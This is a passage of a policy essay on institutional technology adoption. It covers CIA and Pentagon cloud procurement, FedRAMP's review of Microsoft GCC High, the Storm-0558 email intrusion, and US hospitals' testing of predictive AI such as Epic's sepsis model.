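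IBM protested, having offered a lower price of $93.9 million against Amazon's $148.1 million after the CIA adjusted the bids. GAO upheld the protest in part. It found that the CIA had not compared the two companies' prices for one data-processing task on a common basis. It also found that the CIA had relaxed a requirement for Amazon alone, letting it certify only its own software, and not the third-party software it supplied, as free of viruses. GAO recommended reopening the competition, and Amazon sued.

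Judge Wheeler (2013) let the award stand in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*. He held that IBM never had a chance of winning, that it appeared to have created the pricing dispute on purpose, and that the virus clause was redundant. IBM strongly denied manipulating its price.

The dispute also shows that public reports of failures affecting early users can be too thin for later adopters to act on. IBM argued that the CIA had ignored press reports of outages at Amazon. The CIA's evaluators had seen the reports but decided that they contained too little detail about whether Amazon had broken its service commitments to justify a lower rating. GAO accepted this.

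Amazon's classified cloud opened in July 2014 for top-secret work, and versions for secret and unclassified work followed from 2017, according to the *Strategic Plan to Advance Cloud Computing in the Intelligence Community* (2019) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. ODNI had also made the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for a second cloud, which the government designed and built itself for analysing very large amounts of data. The intelligence agencies therefore never put everything on Amazon, but they did share a great deal of risk. In their common computing environment, according to the plan, a risk that one agency accepts "is effectively accepted by all".

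In November 2020 the CIA signed a successor contract with Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, which would compete for orders over 15 years. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that procurement documents put its size at "tens of billions" of dollars and that the CIA never disclosed a ceiling. The CIA would not confirm the suppliers' names to C4ISRNET (2020), which got most of them from the companies. Amazon was then still the only supplier with every security classification the agencies needed, so the five were not equal choices.

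### The Pentagon follows the CIA's example

The Pentagon used cloud services but was slow to build a shared cloud. Congress told it in December 2011 to plan a move to the cloud, and it published its first cloud strategy in July 2012, while the CIA was still choosing a supplier. From December 2014 it let each part of the department buy its own services. By May 2018 there were more than 500 separate cloud projects, "each procured, managed, and secured individually", according to the *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) by the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

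James Mattis, who became defence secretary in 2017, worried that these systems could not share data and were not consistently secure. That autumn Pentagon officials went to the CIA to learn from its experience. A Pentagon official who attended the meetings told the inspector general that in 2013 the CIA had lacked technical staff who understood the basics of cloud computing, so it chose one supplier because securing several clouds at once would have been harder. By the time of his interview, he said, the CIA had staff who could manage several clouds, but the Pentagon did not, so it would also start with one supplier.

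This is the most direct evidence that an agency gained cloud expertise by using the cloud, but it is one official's second-hand account, from an office that was promoting the single-supplier plan. It also does not separate what CIA staff learned on the job from the skills that new hires brought with them.

In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single-supplier contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Its business case compared five options against eight objectives. Keeping the existing approach met none of them, using a single supplier met seven, and using several suppliers met three. Under the chosen single-supplier option, 80% of the department's applications would move to one company's cloud.

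Lawsuits and protests began within two weeks. Oracle and IBM objected to the single-supplier design and lost. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and Amazon sued in December. In February 2020 a court stopped work because it found that Amazon was likely to prove that the Pentagon had wrongly assessed one part of Microsoft's price. Amazon also alleged improper pressure from President Trump.

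The inspector general's findings in April 2020 were mixed:

- Choosing a single supplier was reasonable and lawful, and so were the technical requirements. The review did not ask whether Microsoft deserved to win.
- Staff handling the award had wrongly sent Amazon confidential material from Microsoft's bid.
- Two officials had broken ethics rules. One of them, Deap Ubhi, had worked on early market research before leaving for a job at Amazon. The other, Stacy Cummings, took part in meetings about the contract while she owned Microsoft shares.
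- The officials who chose Microsoft said that nobody had pressured them. But the inspector general could not fully examine the White House's role, because Pentagon lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about it.

On 6 July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* cited "evolving requirements, increased cloud conversancy, and industry advances". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cancels disputed JEDI cloud contract with Microsoft* (2021) pointed out that the announcement did not directly mention Amazon's lawsuit. The department also conceded in the announcement that it still had unmet needs for commercial cloud services at all three classification levels.

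The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), took another 17 months. In December 2022 Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon won the right to compete for up to $9 billion in orders, Fortune (2022) reported.

| | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Single-supplier contract | Amazon, February 2013 | Microsoft, October 2019 |
| Maximum value | $600 million over the first period | $10 billion over ten years |
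| What became of it | Court let it stand, October 2013 | Pentagon cancelled it, July 2021 |
| Top-secret service under it | From July 2014 | None before cancellation |
| Contract with several suppliers | November 2020, five companies | December 2022, four companies |
| Maximum value | Undisclosed, "tens of billions" | $9 billion |

### What the delay cost and what it avoided

The CIA and the Pentagon differed in more than their caution. The Pentagon is far larger, and its $10 billion contract gave losing bidders more reason to fight. The CIA's main legal dispute lasted about eight months, while the disputes over JEDI lasted nearly three years. The Pentagon's leaders wanted to move faster after 2017, and most of the delay came from litigation and the department's own mistakes.

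If JEDI had gone ahead as planned, most of the Pentagon's applications would have depended on one company, and a single fault could have affected them all. The department avoided this by accident and ended up with four suppliers. It also got a chance to see whether the reasons for choosing one supplier had been right.

One reason was the cost of administering orders. The contracting officer estimated that each order would cost about $127,900 to administer if several suppliers competed for it and about $2,600 if there was only one supplier. She expected 4,032 orders a year and a saving of more than $500 million over the contract. But her figures give a saving of $505 million for 4,032 orders over the whole contract, so either the saving or the number of orders was wrong by a factor of ten. She also warned that a single competitive order could take up to a year.

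AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* reports that the multi-supplier contract had produced just over 200 orders by its fourth year, and that an order took 45 business days on average. By the officer's estimates, administering 200 orders would cost about $25 million more with several suppliers than with one. That is less than 1% of the $3.9 billion in orders that MeriTalk reported. The comparison is rough, because easier ordering under JEDI might have attracted many more small orders. Still, the fear that competition would overwhelm the department with paperwork looks exaggerated.

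The other reason was skill. The Pentagon had planned to learn on one cloud before trying several, but it went straight to several. By its own account it had become more familiar with the cloud in the meantime, presumably through those hundreds of scattered projects. This weakens the argument that an institution must repeat each stage another went through, but not the argument that it must gain experience somewhere.

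Auditors were less confident about the Pentagon's skills. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2022) checked the department against 14 requirements from the White House budget office. The department met all nine on security and procurement but only two of the five on workforce. The workforce gaps included identifying the skills it would need in future. GAO made no such assessment of the CIA, so the two workforces cannot be compared directly.

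The Pentagon also had trouble tracking its cloud spending. GAO's 2022 audit found that this spending was probably higher than the department reported. In 2023 GAO found that the department could not track the fees that suppliers charge for moving data out of their clouds, which are part of the cost of leaving a supplier. Officials put these fees at less than 1% of known cloud spending, but that estimate leaves out any spending the department has not identified.

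The problem persisted after the move to four suppliers. In March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told senators that the existing contract was not the best way to see spending, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon wants greater visibility into cloud spending with JWCC Next overhaul* (2026). She said that with its successor, due for award in early 2027, "we're going to know where all of the cloud compute is". Two months earlier, the inspector general had opened an audit of cloud contracts awarded without competition, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

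The Pentagon lost track of its clouds because many offices adopted them separately, with approval, before the centre had a common way to buy and count them. Offices can adopt technology quickly even when the centre is slow. This blind spot differs from the one that critics of delay usually describe.

### How much the CIA's praise is worth

CIA officials have called their cloud a great success for security. In 2017 the agency's chief information officer, John Edwards, said nothing in computing is invincible "but this is pretty close", according to Defense One's *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says*. A year later, according to Defense One's *CIA Official*, Sean Roche, a senior official in the agency's digital directorate, said the cloud "on its weakest day" was more secure than the older kind of system.

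Both men were speaking at Amazon's conference for public-sector customers, about a product their agency had chosen. Edwards said that agencies' use of the cloud was growing by more than 200% a year and that more than 4,000 developers were working on one of its services, but these numbers measured popularity. Neither official gave the number of break-ins, the time taken to fix known flaws, or the results of tests by hired attackers, before or after the move.

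Roche argued that agencies that add security software to decades-old systems are always behind, particularly when they do not fully understand how those systems are set up. This is plausible, and a supplier that maintains thousands of identical machines can clearly keep them up to date more easily. Edwards pointed out that the CIA's cloud has no connection to the internet and sits on the agency's guarded premises. But those protections would help an old data centre in the same building just as much, so they do not show that cloud technology itself is safer.

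The CIA may hold measurements that support its officials' claims, and it has good reason not to publish them. Outsiders have only the testimony of people who are informed but have a stake in the matter. One small reason for caution is that in 2019, five years after the cloud opened, ODNI still listed joint attack testing and checks on software during development among the things agencies needed to do.

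### AI on classified networks

Analysts on a classified network cannot reach public AI services, so any model they use for classified work must be installed inside the network, along with the specialised processors it needs. A cloud supplier that already has cleared engineers and working data centres there can probably do this much faster than an agency starting with nothing. ODNI's 2019 plan listed AI among the main reasons for expanding the cloud, well before chatbots were common.

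Later events fit this account. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had set up OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a top-secret cloud cut off from the internet. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude models for national security customers and said that agencies working at the highest levels of secrecy already had them.

These announcements do not show that the 2013 contract was decisive. Microsoft was not the CIA's original supplier, and joined the intelligence agencies' cloud companies only in 2020. The early contract could still have helped indirectly, if the agencies learned from managing Amazon's cloud how to take on others. The Pentagon official's account of the CIA makes this argument, which is reasonable, but nobody can observe what would have happened without those years of practice. The Pentagon's own experience is a partial test. When it cancelled JEDI in 2021,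 it named an AI programme among the things that had increased its unmet needs, so its late start seems to have set it back. Yet it later moved to mass use of generative AI through the GenAI.mil platform, before it had fixed its cloud contract.

The extent of AI use in the intelligence agencies by late 2026 is hard to establish because they do not file the AI inventories that civilian agencies do. Commercial models were available on their most secret networks, but suppliers' announcements of this do not show how many analysts use the models or for what. Some analysts may use one to summarise cables, which they could easily go back to doing by hand. Others may depend on one to decide which intercepts a person ever reads, and the public cannot tell how common that is.

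## What government buyers can see inside a cloud supplier

Amazon built the CIA's cloud on government premises, for the intelligence agencies alone. Most government buyers instead rent a service that the supplier runs in its own buildings, so most of what they know about its security comes from the supplier.

Some people think cautious buyers make products safer for everyone, because a large customer that refuses to buy until a supplier meets its standards gives the supplier a reason to improve. Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, took this position in July 2026. According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), he thinks companies that cannot quickly fix dangerous flaws should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies. Some companies had complained that they lacked the resources to fix flaws within days.

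If this is right, caution protects those who wait and also improves the technology itself, which goes beyond the brake claim. The argument has three premises.

1. The buyer can withhold approval, and the supplier believes that it would.
2. The buyer can judge the supplier's evidence, which takes expertise and visibility.
3. The supplier obeys, and fixes what the buyer objects to.

Other customers benefit only if the fix also reaches the product they use. This is not automatic, since Microsoft, for example, sells the US government separate versions of its office software.

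### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

In 2011 the Obama administration adopted a "Cloud First" policy, which required agencies to use cloud tools wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. At the time, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes read the same federal security rules differently. That December the White House budget office created FedRAMP so that a single review, usually in five steps, could serve all agencies.

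1. The supplier writes a security plan, which describes how its service meets a standard list of federal requirements.
2. An outside assessor tests the service and reports the results. FedRAMP accredits the assessment firms, but the supplier hires and pays the one that examines it.
3. An agency that wants the service reviews the plan and the report and, if satisfied, formally accepts the risk of using it. It can start using the service at once.
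4. FedRAMP's own office, in the General Services Administration (GSA), reviews the same material. If it approves, other agencies can rely on the result. Its public list of cloud services also shows those still under review.
5. The supplier files monthly updates on flaws and repairs, which each agency is supposed to read.

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that 15 of the 24 large agencies surveyed said they sometimes used cloud services from outside FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising them. One agency used 90 such services. The auditors also examined ten systems at four agencies and found complete summaries of the security tests for only three of them.

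Agencies could not see much either. They had access to a supplier's documents for 30 days at a time, though they could renew it. The monthly updates came as copy-protected files that staff could not load into their own monitoring tools. FedRAMP sent alerts about new updates only to agencies that had switched the feature on, and some agencies did not know it existed.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that authorizations rose by 60% between 2019 and 2023 but that some agencies still used services without one. The budget office had not fully acted on GAO's advice to monitor this. Suppliers have less reason to fear being refused authorization if they can sell to agencies without it.

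### GCC High, 2020 to 2024

GCC High is a package of Microsoft email, meeting and document services for highly sensitive government data. In March 2026 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published a history of its approval, based on internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some interviewees spoke anonymously, and Microsoft disputes parts of the account.

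The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after its own staff and an outside assessor had reviewed it, and soon deployed it across the department. The application reached FedRAMP's office that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for data-flow diagrams, which show how data travels from server to server and where it is encrypted on the way. A service can encrypt data for most of its route and still leave it readable at one point, where an intruder could copy it. Microsoft said that drawing the diagrams for every service was too hard, so the reviewers asked it to begin with email. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers then supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had the detail they wanted, and the reviewers never moved on to other services. They told ProPublica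 that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the drawings, which he said meant "there was always something missing." Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible. Two people who had helped build its government cloud services said instead that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map products that rest on decades-old code. If they are right, the problem was worse than reluctance, because Microsoft could not show FedRAMP how its products fit together without first working that out itself.

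A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the two outside assessors Microsoft had hired, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft submitted every diagram the rules required.

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. He wrote, "We still lack visibility into the security gaps," and told the company it would have to start again.

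This refusal lasted less than a year. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department took Microsoft's side. The department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, had decided to adopt GCC High in 2020. (Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hire was unrelated to the approval.) By the time of the meeting, other agencies and military contractors such as Boeing were also using the product. Some contractors worried that they were breaking Pentagon rules by using a product that FedRAMP had not approved.

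Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the dispute over diagrams and tried to examine the evidence directly. The team got through only email and Teams, two of the many services. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

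It recommended approval anyway, with conditions, largely because refusal would have affected the agencies already using GCC High. FedRAMP approved the product on 26 December 2024 and attached a report warning of unknown risks. Microsoft says it never received the team's criticisms and has since met the conditions.

FedRAMP now has less capacity to check cloud services. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, reduced FedRAMP's staff to about two dozen, and the programme's annual budget of $10 million is its lowest in a decade. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is to ensure agencies have enough information to weigh the risks, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. That leaves the judgement to agencies, which often lack the staff to make it.

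### Why the refusal did not hold

FedRAMP's reviewers had the expertise to judge GCC High. They knew which diagram they needed and what its absence meant. They also knew that they couldn't see enough of the system, which was reason enough to withhold approval. Microsoft did not fully comply. The power to withhold approval might have changed that, but the government had lost it during the long review.

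A supplier has reason to meet a buyer's demand when

chance of refusal × value of the lost sales > cost of meeting the demand

Suppose the sales are worth 100 and meeting the demand would cost the supplier 20. The supplier will comply if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 20%. Now suppose the unresolved risk would cost the agencies 10 on average. Before any agency uses the product, doing without it might cost them 2, so they will refuse the product if the supplier doesn't comply, and the supplier knows this. Once whole departments have moved their email, replacing the product might cost 30. Accepting the risk is now cheaper than refusing, so the supplier can expect approval whether or not it complies. Wider use also raises the value of the sales, but this gives the agencies no leverage if the chance of refusal is close to zero.

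Microsoft's conduct fits this account, but it is also consistent with the company being unable to draw the diagrams. Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, makes the related argument in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that a recent Microsoft outage exposed the risks of being locked in to one supplier.

The final decision has a reasonable defence. The Justice Department saw the cloud as an improvement on the government's old data centres, and if it was right, withdrawing GCC High in 2024 might have made its data less safe. ProPublica did not link any particular break-in to the missing diagrams. The more serious mistake came earlier, when the rules let agencies deploy a product before FedRAMP had finished reviewing it.

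FedRAMP was slow, but agencies adopted the service before its review was finished. They therefore had none of the protection that waiting can bring, and FedRAMP lost its chance to bargain. A rule against using a service before central approval would have preserved FedRAMP's power to refuse. But agencies had begun doing their own reviews partly because of FedRAMP's backlog, and a strict rule would have kept them on old systems for longer or tempted more of them to buy outside the programme. Such a rule would probably work only if FedRAMP were much larger.

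### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive Defense Department systems. The department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met this rule by having "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, supervise the foreign engineers.

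Many escorts were former military staff hired for their security clearances. They could see what the engineers were doing but often lacked the skill to understand it.

Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about this. Microsoft replied that it had disclosed the arrangement and the government had approved it. The security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, partly supports both sides. About two thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft explained in several paragraphs that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention that some of those people were foreigners working in China. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan.

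John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". But buyers would struggle to know what to ask about an arrangement nobody had described to them. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the assessor it paid, but not directly to federal officials.

The company announced that same month that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon work. It defended the old arrangement as "tightly monitored and supplemented by layers of security mitigations". ProPublica had exposed a serious vulnerability but no known theft of data. ProPublica reported that in September the Pentagon barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems concerned. Suppliers must also keep logs that identify the escort, the engineer, the engineer's country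 and the commands carried out.

Microsoft used the same arrangement in GCC High, which hosted the Justice Department's email, although the department barred foreigners from helping to maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver. An employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of the arrangement from the press, after the department had been a customer for five years. Microsoft acknowledges that its written plan for the department left out the foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers in government systems.

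### Storm-0558 and the State Department's alert

In one case a customer saw more than the supplier did. In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

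When someone signs in to Microsoft's email, the company's system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys and signed passes of their own. Several failures at Microsoft made this possible:

- The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped altogether that year after the process caused a major outage.
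- The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open the accounts of organisations as well.
- Microsoft did not check whether it had issued the passes that its systems accepted.

By March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

The State Department had bought an expensive licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its security staff used the log to learn which applications normally opened mail, and wrote a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to raise an alert when anything else did. On 16 June 2023 the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft that day. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices. It took ten days to discover the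 forged passes, and while investigating it identified the other 21 victims.

The Commerce Department, whose secretary was among those hacked, used the same email service without the licence for extra logging. It learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after the State Department's alert. Microsoft first told it the theft had taken place on 21 June, but later records showed that the hackers had been in its accounts since 6 June. Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the department, but the log recorded only what happened from then on. British victims lacked the log too. The UK's cyber security agency spent the first two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, because Microsoft's initial advice had pointed to the wrong kind of attack.

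Two departments of one government used the same service, and the same hackers attacked both in the same weeks, but only the department with the log noticed. Tests of early and late adopters usually lack such a close comparison. The log was not the only difference, however, because the State Department's staff had spent three years working on suspicious access to mailboxes and may have been unusually good at detecting it before they bought the log. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

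The State Department's alert also helped the other victims. Shared dependence spreads a supplier's faults, but it can spread a warning as well. Suppose that each of the 22 organisations had a 3% chance of noticing the hackers, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.97^22 = 49%

If good logs and better staff raised each organisation's chance to 20%, the figure would be 99%. The real chances are unknown, and organisations that lack the same log will all miss the same attack. Still, the calculation suggests that suppliers should not charge extra for security logs, since much of the benefit goes to customers who did not buy them.

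The Board likewise recommended that suppliers provide logs free and keep them for at least six months, and that FedRAMP require this. By then Microsoft had stopped charging extra for its detailed logs. The Board also concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It noted that other big cloud suppliers had protections Microsoft lacked, and that Microsoft had relied on a customer to discover the theft.

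FedRAMP had approved the version of Microsoft's cloud that the hackers entered. The Board found that federal requirements did not consistently include sound handling of signing keys, so a careful review against those requirements could have missed the weakness. An agency that kept its email on its own servers would not have been exposed to the stolen key, though it would still have been exposed to other attacks.

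### What gave buyers visibility

| Buyer or reviewer | Used the service? | Logs or documents | Staff able to interpret them | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, GCC High | Reviewed it | Incomplete | Yes | That it could not see enough |
| Justice Department, GCC High | Yes, from 2020 | Security plan that omitted foreign engineers | Own reviewers, who accepted it | Learned of the engineers from the press |
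| Pentagon, Microsoft's cloud | Yes | Security plan that omitted foreign engineers | Escorts often not | Learned of the engineers from the press |
| State Department, email | Yes | Detailed log, at extra cost | Yes | Found the hackers |
| Commerce Department, email | Yes | No detailed log until after the attack | Could not be tested | Learned of the hackers from Microsoft |

Four of the five used the service, and only one of those four found the problem itself. FedRAMP's reviewers, who were assessing GCC High for others, had a clearer idea of what was missing than the department that had relied on it for years.

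This weakens one part of the blind spot claim. Some visibility does come only with use or purchase, as the claim assumes, since the State Department had to be a customer to get its log. But use brought visibility only to a customer that paid for the right records and had people to read them. A late adopter that skips the service loses an opportunity that most adopters do not use.

The power to refuse a supplier helps a buyer get records that the supplier would rather not produce or would rather sell separately. Most of the evidence here comes from a failure, in which FedRAMP could not get the diagrams once refusal had become impractical. The Pentagon's 2025 rules are a more hopeful example because they make logs a condition of doing business, though someone will still have to read the logs.

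### Has FedRAMP raised suppliers' standards?

No published evidence clearly shows that FedRAMP has made agencies' data more secure. GAO's 2019 survey comes closest. Eleven agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten said it was about as secure as before, and one said it was less secure because the agency had lost control and insight after moving to the cloud. Two did not answer. These are agencies' opinions about their own data, and they don't separate the effect of FedRAMP from the effect of moving to the cloud. eWeek's *Federal IT Pros Vent FedRAMP Frustrations* reported an earlier survey in which 55% of federal officials did not believe that the programme had increased security.

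Of the 23 agencies that answered GAO's question, 22 found the outside assessments useful, partly because they saved time. That is weak evidence that the assessments were accurate, because an agency that relies on an assessor to avoid repeating the work will rarely find out what the assessor missed. The GCC High reviewers' account suggests that assessors could miss a lot.

Suppliers put effort into FedRAMP. Of the 47 that answered GAO's survey, 36 called the resources it required a major or moderate challenge. Some of those resources probably went into better security and some into paperwork, but the survey doesn't distinguish the two. FedRAMP may also mostly select suppliers whose security was already good. Amazon and Google may have produced their diagrams easily because they had built their systems from scratch, as Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, told ProPublica.

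Better evidence would come from comparing how quickly suppliers fix known flaws before and after they apply for approval, or from comparing the government and commercial versions of one product. Public scrutiny has changed suppliers' behavior somewhat more clearly than FedRAMP has. Microsoft stopped using its China-based engineers within weeks of a news report and dropped its charge for logs in the months after the Storm-0558 intrusion. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security. But such scrutiny usually comes after the damage or the exposure.

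FedRAMP is now trying to measure results through a faster process called 20x, which scores services on security indicators, whereas suppliers used to write descriptions of their safeguards. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to gain 20x's mid-level certification under the full 2026 rules. ChatGPT and a government version of Google's Gemini hold pilot certifications, and nearly 100 products are in the queue, including at least one from Anthropic.

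FedRAMP said in November 2026 that products it had certified in the pilot, before the new rules came out, were already in wide use across government, though it lacked the data to show this. Their case only partly resembles that of GCC High, because they passed a pilot review first. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, sees a similar pattern in the free or cheap AI offers agencies are accepting, and compares them with the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s. Agencies that use a chatbot only for drafting could still drop it easily, so they are in a better position to demand logs and test results now than they will be after rebuilding their work around it.

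## Hospitals: learning from approved AI and losing sight of banned AI

The State Department caught the hackers because it had the log and staff who could read it. US hospitals allow a broader test of whether institutions that use a technology learn to judge it. More than 2,000 of them answer a yearly survey about their software, which now includes a question about whether they test their AI on their own patients.

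Much of this AI makes predictions, such as which inpatients will deteriorate or who will miss an appointment. A model can work well where its developer tested it and badly in a hospital with different patients or record-keeping habits, so a careful hospital compares the predictions with what happened to its own patients. It also checks for bias, such as more false alarms for one racial group than for another.

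### Which hospitals check their models

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US health department report by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), found that among hospitals using predictive AI, the share testing most or all of their models rose between 2023 and 2024 from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But 15% did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, even though the survey asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's computing.

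The 2024 figures vary widely by type of hospital. The last two columns count only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests most or all models for accuracy | Tests most or all models for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |
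| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Records software from Epic, the market leader | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Records software from other companies | 50% | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals use predictive AI least and check it least, but the change over time gives little support to the idea that use builds judgement. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of independent hospitals using predictive AI rose from 31% to 37%, while the share of those users testing it for accuracy went from 44% to 41%. The small fall means little, because the samples differ from year to year and fewer than 200 independent users answered in 2024. Testing became much more common only in multi-hospital systems, which have more resources, where the share of users testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Hospitals in these systems can also rely on tests run by a central team, which the survey counts.

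Independent hospitals' low adoption offsets some of their weak checking. Multiplying the columns shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they tested most of it for accuracy, compared with about 21% of hospitals in systems. Patients of either kind were therefore about equally likely to be at a hospital with largely untested models, although the independents that did adopt AI were much less careful.

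Building models seems to matter more than using them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported from Nong's study that testing was more common among hospitals that developed their own tools than among those that took an algorithm from their records supplier. This is also a correlation, which could arise because hospitals that can afford data scientists can both build and test models.

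The most careful hospitals were not the first to adopt generative AI, the kind that writes text. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) compares hospitals that had it in their records system in 2024 with those that planned to within a year. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and also monitored them in use, were 12 percentage points less likely to have started already than those that did only one of the three, after adjusting for size, ownership and records supplier. Yet only about 20% of the hospitals that did all three had no plans to adopt it in the coming year, compared with 52% of those that did none. These hospitals look like good examples of the learning part of the brake claim, since they waited briefly and had the skill to use the time. But the survey covers only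 one point in time, so it cannot show that their checking caused the wait.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. That figure includes tools outside the records system, which the 2024 figure left out. Without those tools, use rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common application, used by 73% of hospitals, drafts clinical notes from a recording of the consultation.

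### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it within hours. Epic built a model into its records software to score each inpatient's risk. The model became one of the most widely used sepsis warnings in US hospitals, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters but kept its details proprietary.

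Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with outcomes for adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of about 38,000 hospital stays. The usual measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

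In the paper, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues also reported how the model performed at a typical alert setting. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about 12%, involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of all stays. An alert therefore gives a busy nurse little reason to act.

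One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the researchers considered too imprecise to show whether and when a patient developed it. Timing matters because a warning is useful only before doctors have noticed the problem. In 2024 another Michigan team reported that the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from flagging people whom doctors were already treating.

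Epic released a revised model in 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported. It used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The advice was sensible, but the hospitals that test least are probably also the least able to follow it.

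The history supports part of the blind spot claim. Michigan could test the model because it was a customer and could compare the scores with its own patients' records, which outsiders could not have done in the same way. But many other customers had the same opportunity. Michigan also had researchers who could define sepsis for themselves and question the supplier's definition, which is the kind of absorptive capacity that the CIA is said to have built up with its cloud. Michigan's published result helped every hospital that used the model, including those that had done no testing.

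### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

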